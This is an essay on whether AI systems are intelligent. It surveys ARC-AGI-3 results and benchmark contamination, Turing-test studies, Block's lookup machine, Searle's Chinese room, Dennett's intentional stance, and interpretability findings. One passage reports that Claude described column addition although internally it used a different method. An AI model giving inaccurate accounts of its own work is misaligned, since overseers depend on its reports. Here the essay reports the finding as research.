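The 2020 winner tried enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The leading method in 2024 trained a neural network further on each puzzle's examples before it answered. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes programs that propose a solution, check it and revise it, sometimes using very small networks with no earlier training. Language models that answered immediately did badly throughout. Results improved in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

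ARC Prize believes that models have since practised on the first two tests, whether or not their makers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. A company can also have a model invent similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, train on the correct solutions and repeat the process millions of times, which is a more sophisticated way of filling the lookup table. For this reason, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in the third test unlike the public ones.

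Progress on the third test was still very fast. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto noted that Sol's predecessor had scored only 0.43% three months earlier, and that if the trend continued, scores would be near the maximum by the end of the year.

Some of the progress may be narrower than it looks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, but the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

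### What Astra's two scores show

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores mostly shows how much worse the model does when it can't look back at its earlier work. With the harness that keeps its reasoning, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That setting would have left little reasoning to preserve, so a large part of the harness's benefit probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

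The gap doesn't show that the harness solved the games for Astra. When OpenAI questioned Sol's low score in July, Chollet distinguished software made for the benchmark from general settings available to every customer. He accepted the general settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores achieved with software made for the benchmark can be very misleading. A harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

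People remember earlier moves without special help, so the fuller harness arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

The number of moves is more impressive than either score. With the fuller harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, describing the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

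So Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in very few moves. But we can't calculate Chollet's ratio for it, because OpenAI hasn't published how much practice on similar games went into its training. The human players' earlier experience isn't counted either, and some may have spent years playing video games. And *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) warns that correct answers to ARC-style puzzles may not show whether a model has grasped the intended idea.

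ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, although others have. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a small part of the skills this covers. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect, whereas someone learning to run a restaurant can't count on any of these conditions.

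ARC Prize warned at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't a case of raising the standard after a system has met it. Still, ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and is already considering what the next test should measure. It would help to know which result, if any, would lead it to stop making new tests.

### Whether people are general

Chollet measures machines against people because he sees no other range of tasks we can sensibly assess. He doesn't think people can learn everything. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but would be useless on Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot.

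In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and argue against calling human intelligence general at all. They argue that we seem general to ourselves because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program and seems good only because other people are worse.

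Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, brains are general in the way a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He argued that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

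Both sides have a point, but neither gives "general" a very useful meaning. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory would also be general in Hassabis's sense, and nothing that could ever exist would be general in the sense that Goldfeder and colleagues attack.

Their mathematical argument uses the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose you see three coin tosses and have to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four tosses, and for every one that ends in heads there is another that starts the same way and ends in tails. If all 16 count equally, every rule for guessing is right exactly half the time. The theorem extends this to learning in general. Averaged over every possible problem, no method beats any other, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

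But the problems people care about are not an even sample of all possible problems, a point Chollet had made about the same theorem in 2019. The theorem rules out a system that is better than others at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at everything anyone would want done.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that a system with limited resources will do better at one task if it doesn't have to learn unrelated ones. For example, they would not expect a machine that also folds laundry to match AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They accept that learning related tasks together can help. In ARC-AGI-3, a general-purpose model has done very well. A small network built for these games won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, far below Astra's later scores, but the games were different and the test was designed to make specialising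 difficult.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. Like Chollet, they would measure it by how quickly a system learns, but they would not use human performance as the standard for progress. The definition is broad for a proposal that favours specialisation, though the system would not have to master all the tasks at once. They do not specify what makes a task useful, so two people could agree on how fast a system learns and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

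## Whether human-like behaviour is enough for a mind

Someone could accept that GPT-6 Astra learns new games in fewer moves than most people and still want to know whether it thinks. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people use the word, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he considered absurd.

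Turing's game has three players, who communicate by typed messages. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the machine and one human player each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

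The players only type, so a machine doesn't lose for lacking skin or a voice, but the interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined player takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gives 105621, which is 100 too low, whereas a pocket calculator's correct answer would suggest that the player was a machine.

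Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose the imitation game. He called this a very strong objection, but said it needn't trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Passing the test is therefore supposed to count for a lot, even though failing it proves little. Turing set no pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted five minutes and 70% come from his separate forecast about computers around the year 2000.

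### Language models in the three-player game

Many tests of chatbots leave out one of the three players, and *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) even describes the two-player version as the original. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators who talked to one partner at a time judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time. The two-player version is easier for the machine because a trusting interrogator can judge every partner human, which isn't possible when the interrogator has to choose between two partners.

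Jones and Bergen (2026) kept all three players in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose results they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to talk to a person and a machine on a split screen and decide which was the person. The median conversation was only eight messages long.

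OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included some recent news and facts about the study. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, GPT-4o played with the short prompt, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, played without one. ELIZA needs no prompt because it follows fixed rules, looking for key words such as "father" and replying with a stock question about them.

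The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. An interrogator guessing at random would choose it half the time. The last column comes from a later study with 205 Prolific volunteers, in which every game lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
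|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did better than the real people it played against. The case for LLaMa is weaker. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its result isn't significantly below 50%, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against students, but it could easily have done so with a true rate of 40%, which would mean the students could tell it apart fairly often. ELIZA's low scores at least show that the interrogators weren't choosing at random.

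A smaller study in Finnish has the same weakness. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, in which the judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% and undecided in the rest. The model met the criterion for passing that the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games were too few to rule out that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

The persona made a large difference. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result, because every AI system needs instructions. That's fair, but people did important work in choosing this persona, trying five prompts on seven models before settling on it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. Nobody gave the human witnesses a persona, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might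 have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be an introverted 19-year-old.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, the sort of question Turing had in mind, in only 12%. They mostly explained their choices by writing style and the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures human-likeness more than intelligence, and strictly speaking it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

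### A machine that only looks up its replies

Better interrogators wouldn't remove Ned Block's well-known objection to the test, which is based on a machine that looks up its replies. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes how such a machine could keep up a sensible conversation for an hour. A huge team of programmers would first write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might use only replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. After the interrogator's next message, it finds the conversations that start with all three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is over.

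Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays superbly, but onlookers would stop calling him a genius once they found out he was copying.

For Block, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, but that process doesn't have to be human. If Martians wrote good journal articles and made enjoyable films, he thought it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He needed only one kind of process that clearly isn't enough for intelligence, and he used the example of looking up stored replies.

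*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A questioner might try to expose that lack by asking about this morning's news. Block replies that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, and that ignorance of current events isn't stupidity.

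The machine would have to be absurdly large. Suppose that a conversation lasts only 500 characters, fewer than 100 words, and that the players use just 26 letters and a space. The number of possible strings is

> 27⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷¹⁶

Most 500-letter strings are gibberish. But Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which would still leave about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, plausible strings. For a full hour of conversation, Block arrived at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings by assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each. Both numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

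This didn't worry him, because he was attacking the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly. That is a claim about what a word means, so one conceivable exception is enough to refute it, whether or not anyone could build the machine.

Someone who has just had a long conversation with a machine may want to know what to conclude from it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) argues that passing the test is overwhelming evidence of intelligence, though not a logical guarantee. He treats the test as an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which someone gradually convinces a doubter by answering unpredictable questions. For example, if a friend claims she can tell two brands of cola apart, you can pour 20 cups, choosing the brand at random each time, and have her name each one. The chance of her getting them all right by guessing is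 less than one in a million.

In the same way, each extra character in a Turing test makes it harder for a lookup machine to keep going. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, works out the longest test that such a machine could support from the size of its store and how densely it can hold information. In a rough version of the calculation, the machine needs one reply for each thing that the interrogator might type, so only the interrogator's characters count. At one bit per character, each character doubles the number of replies. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and a lookup machine would use all of them after about 400 characters. With the 300-character limit in Jones and Bergen's game, the interrogator would reach that total during the second long message. Doubling the radius of the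 store would make room for only three more characters.

So if a machine of ordinary size replies sensibly in a long conversation, it almost certainly isn't looking up whole conversations. It must be working out its replies in a more compact way that also covers questions nobody prepared for. We can therefore infer something about the machine's process from its behaviour, and rule out Block's machine for any system that people could actually talk to.

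A limit on storage doesn't rule out everything Block had in mind. He suggested that a small set of stored conversations plus some of ELIZA's tricks might imitate an ordinary person, since ordinary people get bored and misread things. He also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It needn't store any conversations, so its storage doesn't grow out of control as the test gets longer. Block thought such a computer arguably wouldn't be thinking, even though it would type exactly what you would. Intuition is much less clear here than with the lookup machine, and he admitted that he hadn't given the full argument.

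### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room argument applies to any program, however compact. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and he uses an English rule book to choose which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of those he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside take his replies for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He argued that a computer doesn't either, since it does nothing with the symbols that he couldn't do by hand.

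Searle's story of a man with a rule book makes the work seem much faster than it would be. To produce one word or part of a word, a model like LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications. A person doing one per second without sleep would take about 26,000 years. This doesn't refute Searle, but it is a reason to be wary of intuitions that come from picturing the man at work.

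In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle turned the story into a formal argument:

1. Computer programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols according to their form, which Searle called syntax.
2. Human minds have mental contents. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger, and Searle called this semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
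4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise. Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked that premise in *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They imagined a nineteenth-century critic of the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic moves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that electromagnetism can't be enough for light. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low and they are far too weak to see. The Churchlands argued that Searle's room might be misleading in the same way. Searle replied that physics explains how electromagnetic waves produce light, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers of their own to produce anything.

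That shifts the dispute to the first premise. A program written on paper does nothing, but running it on a computer is a physical process. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. To answer the parody, Searle has to explain why physically running the program can't supply what the program on paper lacks. He thought it could do so only if the hardware happened to share the relevant powers of a brain, but he never identified those powers.

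Searle's 1980 paper had already dealt with several replies. The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

This answer relies on the assumption that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does either. Suppose someone asks him in English what his favourite food is, and he says hamburgers. Someone else asks in Chinese, and the rules produce the characters for steamed fish, which he has never tasted. It isn't obvious that both answers come from the same mind, so defenders of the reply say running the program creates a second one. Neither they nor Searle has shown whether it does.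 Block, who was sceptical about many machines, thought some systems of this kind would be intelligent, provided their internal states affected each other in the way ours do.

The robot reply is to give the computer cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for a hamburger is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that a program alone isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head, handling symbols without knowing that some come from a camera and others move the legs. The reply fails as a defence of strong AI in Searle's original sense, but it's still a serious account of how symbols get their meaning. Many philosophers think that a word's meaning depends partly on its causal links to the world, and the robot's symbols could have those links even if Searle doesn't know about them.

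In the brain-simulator reply, a program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by replacing the rule book with a system of water pipes, in which the man opens and closes valves to match the firings. He found it absurd to say that the man or the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

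However, the pattern seems to control everything a person says. In a published response to Searle's paper, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but if Searle were right, she might at some point stop meaning anything by it, and neither she nor her friends could tell when. Many readers find this harder to believe than that the pipes understand Chinese. But both sides rely on intuitions about things nobody has seen, and Block warned that such intuitions are easy to manipulate.

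The other-minds reply is the closest to Turing's view. It holds that we know other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands too. Jones and Bergen attribute a similar thought to Turing, that if we can't tell a person from a machine, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought the Chinese room showed that understanding couldn't just be a program with the right output.

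That answers the reply as he stated it, but it leaves the practical problem of telling whether a machine has a mind. With people, we have more to go on than conversation, since they have brains like ours and learned to speak as we did. Machines don't share these similarities, so we can't use them to infer that a machine has a mind, but their absence isn't evidence that it lacks one. If Searle's argument is right, a program alone isn't enough for a mind, but the argument gives us no test for whether a particular machine has whatever else is needed.

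Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. The room's Chinese is perfect from the start. A computer could translate novels, diagnose illnesses and prove new theorems without contradicting Searle. He didn't even deny that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. Anyone who uses the argument to predict that computers will fail at a task must also assume that the task requires understanding, but in the thought experiment, questions are answered in Chinese without any understanding of the language.

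### Dennett's predictable believers

Searle thought understanding was a fact about what goes on inside a system, beyond how it behaves. Daniel Dennett denied that there was any such extra fact. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a believer.

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics, as when we predict that a dropped alarm clock will hit the floor. We can rely on its design, as when we expect the clock to ring at seven. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, then expecting it to act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. This lets us predict that a woman who sees rain and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, even if we know nothing about her neurons.

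With enough ingenuity, the third method can be applied to anything, so it is justified only when we learn something new from it. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew it would.

Attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat explains little. If we say it believes the room is below 20 degrees and wants it warmer, we correctly predict that the heating will come on, but we could predict the same from the fact that a strip of metal bends as it cools. The "belief" isn't even clearly about rooms, since the same device could control a fish tank. Dennett nevertheless saw no sharp line between thermostats and people, only a huge difference in how much such attributions explain. So he could agree with John McCarthy that thermostats have beliefs, though only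 in a weak sense.

The intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires, is useful for predicting a chess program's moves. An opponent can't calculate what the chips will do. But if the program can win a queen safely, the opponent can assume that it wants to win, has seen the chance and will take the queen. Dennett liked the example of a programmer who complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of code contained that rule, but the description was accurate and useful. The stance has no use for such a program outside chess. We can't say what Deep Blue believed about the weather, or whether it wanted to beat Kasparov more than it wanted to finish by six o'clock.

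A current language model does far better on breadth. If you tell it that your sister is allergic to nuts and later ask for a recipe for her birthday cake, you can expect it to leave out almonds. You can make that prediction only by supposing that the model has taken in the fact and wants to help. The same method also works for contracts and chess, so it covers roughly the range Dennett had in mind.

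Predicting behaviour from beliefs and aims fails more strangely with GPT-4.5 than with people. Jones and Bergen's short prompt gave GPT-4.5 the aim of passing as human, and the model could produce the slang and small talk it needed, since it did so with the persona prompt. A person with that aim and those abilities would probably have used slang and small talk to pass. GPT-4.5 mostly didn't, and lost to the students in 72% of games. It is also unclear whose beliefs we are predicting. With the persona prompt, an interrogator can predict many of the replies by supposing that they come from a shy 19-year-old, although nobody thinks such a person exists in OpenAI's computers.

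Memory also makes it uncertain whether to attribute beliefs to the model. We ordinarily assume that a player who discovers what a key does in an ARC-AGI-3 game will still know it 50 moves later. This assumption works much better for GPT-6 Astra with the fuller harness than with the standard one, where we would have to read its notes before predicting what it "knows". If the beliefs belong to anything, they seem to belong to the model together with its records.

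By Dennett's standard, a current language model has a much better claim to beliefs than a chess program does, though a less consistent one than a person does. Searle would say that we are only treating the model as if it had beliefs, as we do when we say that a plant wants water. Dennett would ask what the "as if" adds once treating the model this way predicts its behaviour well enough, and the two never agreed on an answer.

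Block's lookup machine is as predictable as Aunt Bertha, so by Dennett's standard it ought to count as a believer. But according to Block, Dennett responded to an early version of his argument by requiring that the system produce its sensible replies without an explosive growth in the amount of searching it has to do. Block answered that Dennett had conceded the main point, because this is a condition on what happens inside the system. Block seems to be right. So even for Dennett, it matters how a language model arrives at its replies, and finding out takes experiments on the process as well as conversation.

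## The same answers reached by different processes

Two people can add 36 and 59 and both get 95 by different methods. The first adds in columns. Six and nine make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The second sees that the total must be somewhere from 88 to 97. He also knows that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, so the total must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

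We can't tell from the correct answer who used which method, but we might be able to tell from mistakes. A column adder who forgets the carry says 85, a mistake she can't make on 36 + 53, where there is nothing to carry. An estimator who is off by ten says 85 or 105, and his errors don't depend on carrying. Both can answer 85, so that one mistake wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, but a page of sums probably would be.

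| | Adding in columns | Estimate plus last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wrong answers to 36 + 59 | 85 | 85 or 105 |
| Effect of a carry | Slower, more mistakes | None |
| Intermediate results | 15, then 9 tens | "88 to 97" and "ends in 5" |

### Programs and people thinking aloud

In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wanted a program that solved problems the way people do. To check whether their program, the General Problem Solver, did this, they gave a student a formula in symbolic logic, a second formula to turn it into, and a list of permitted rewriting rules, and had him think aloud as he worked. The program worked on the same problem and printed the goals it set and the rules it tried. Newell and Simon then compared the printout step by step with a transcript of what the student said.

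The program looked for a difference between its current formula and the target formula, then for a rule that removes differences of that kind. The student often did the same, but at other points he worked differently. For instance, he dealt with both halves of a formula at once, while the program took them one at a time. This didn't affect the solution, but it counted against the program as a theory of how the student thought.

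This is far more demanding than comparing answers, because the program can go wrong at every step. But anyone can keep adjusting a program until it fits one transcript, so the program has to be tested on a new problem or a new student.

People's reports of their own thinking can also mislead. Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson later argued that people are fairly reliable when they voice their thoughts as they have them, but much less so when they explain afterwards how they did something. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

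### What counts as the same process

David Marr, who studied vision, also used addition as an example when he set out his three levels of description in a 1982 book. The first level is what a system computes and why. A shop's till adds prices partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order you hand over your shopping. The second level is how the system represents the numbers and which steps it follows. The third is the physical device that carries out the steps.

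Our two adders match at the first level and differ at the second. An old mechanical adding machine, in which a wheel that passes 9 pushes the next wheel on by one, matches the column adder at the second level but differs from her at the third. Definitions of intelligence based purely on performance concern only the first level, while people who ask whether a machine thinks as we do are usually asking about the second.

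Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also follow the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. To test for strong equivalence, he relied on errors, intermediate steps and timing. Raw speed is irrelevant because computers are faster, but the problems that take longer for one system should also take longer for the other. People take longer to add 6 and 9 than 2 and 3, but a calculator chip doesn't.

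Behaviour alone may not show which process produced it. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that a theorist can change how a model represents information, adjust its procedure to compensate, and still predict the same behaviour. With a neural network, researchers can also examine and change the numbers inside it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on this sum. They first trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. Many of that network's units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer, and tested such explanations by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

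The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, while the other combined "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together they gave 95, much as they did for our estimator. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Anthropic's plain-language post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, suggests why Claude's explanation of addition differs from how it adds. Nobody programmed either method. Claude may have learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to find its own way of doing the calculation.

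People may add in a similar way to Claude. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported in 1999 that people use partly different brain areas for exact and approximate sums. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were also no better than Claude at explaining themselves. The result does show that a model's description of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

Some of the other findings look more like ordinary human thought. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento, showing that its answer depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state.

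The method has serious limits. The readable network only approximates the model, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an outside attempt to apply the method to a mechanism researchers already knew, which is a sensible check but doesn't cover 36 + 59. No one seems to have published a repeat of the addition study on a leading 2026 model. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so one might write out 36 + 59 in columns and still internally use something like the two paths to add 6 and 9.

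### Correct grids from unintended rules

We can learn a little more about how a model reached its answer if it states its rule before anyone knows whether the answer is right. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles like those in Chollet's first ARC test but simpler, each about one idea, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave 480 of these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared them with volunteers who had done the same in an earlier study.

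In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. A person described the rule in roughly those terms. Claude, which received the colours as code numbers, wrote that you find the numbers that occur least often, put them in ascending order and take the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but for the row 5, 2, 8 the person's rule gives 2 and Claude's gives 5. Claude's rule fitted all the puzzle's examples and happened to produce the correct grid.

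The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text, could run Python code and had a medium reasoning budget. The last column gives the share of correct grids for which the solver stated an unintended or incorrect rule.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
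| People | 73% | about 7% |

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That's unlikely, but the true gap could still be considerably smaller than the reported one.

The people also saw pictures, whereas the models saw numbers. People given a grid of numbers might well notice the numbers' order too, and Beger and colleagues say that nobody has tested this. They respond that they are challenging the claim that a high score on the text version shows human-like abstraction, and their results are enough to cast doubt on that.

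In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid followed from the rule the model stated. That alone is weak evidence that the models used those rules, since Claude's explanation about carrying also leads to 95. But the check included wrong grids, and a rule that predicts a solver's mistakes is better evidence than one that predicts only its successes.

With pictures, the grid scores instead understated the models' abilities, because the models often identified the intended rule but failed to draw the answer. o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, and for Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%.

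Newer models have worked on similar puzzles, but without stating rules. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles and tested open models on them, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each puzzle had ten test grids, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that only happens to work. Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.5% of the grids correct, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

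The models are partly inconsistent. But if a model had a 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, regardless of the others, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that the models apply a good rule fairly steadily on some puzzles and lack one on others.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, which were similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules were quite different. Representations of puzzles about the same concept, such as inside and outside, were less similar. So the models seem to form stable abstractions, but not the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. We would need to know how people's minds group the same puzzles before we could say that these abstractions are unlike ours.

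### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher can learn a lot from an exam with only a few questions because students misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it that way and write her haikus that way. If her definition is correct, her haikus probably will be too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an exam is a valid test of a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the same ways people do. Otherwise the machine could pass without understanding the concept, which the paper calls "potemkin understanding" after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

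In the first example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept they had defined correctly, they then had to recognise examples, produce examples, and edit texts to fit or not fit the concept.

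The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the first rate so that 1 is equivalent to guessing, so 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are unscaled, so 0.40 means that 40% were wrong.

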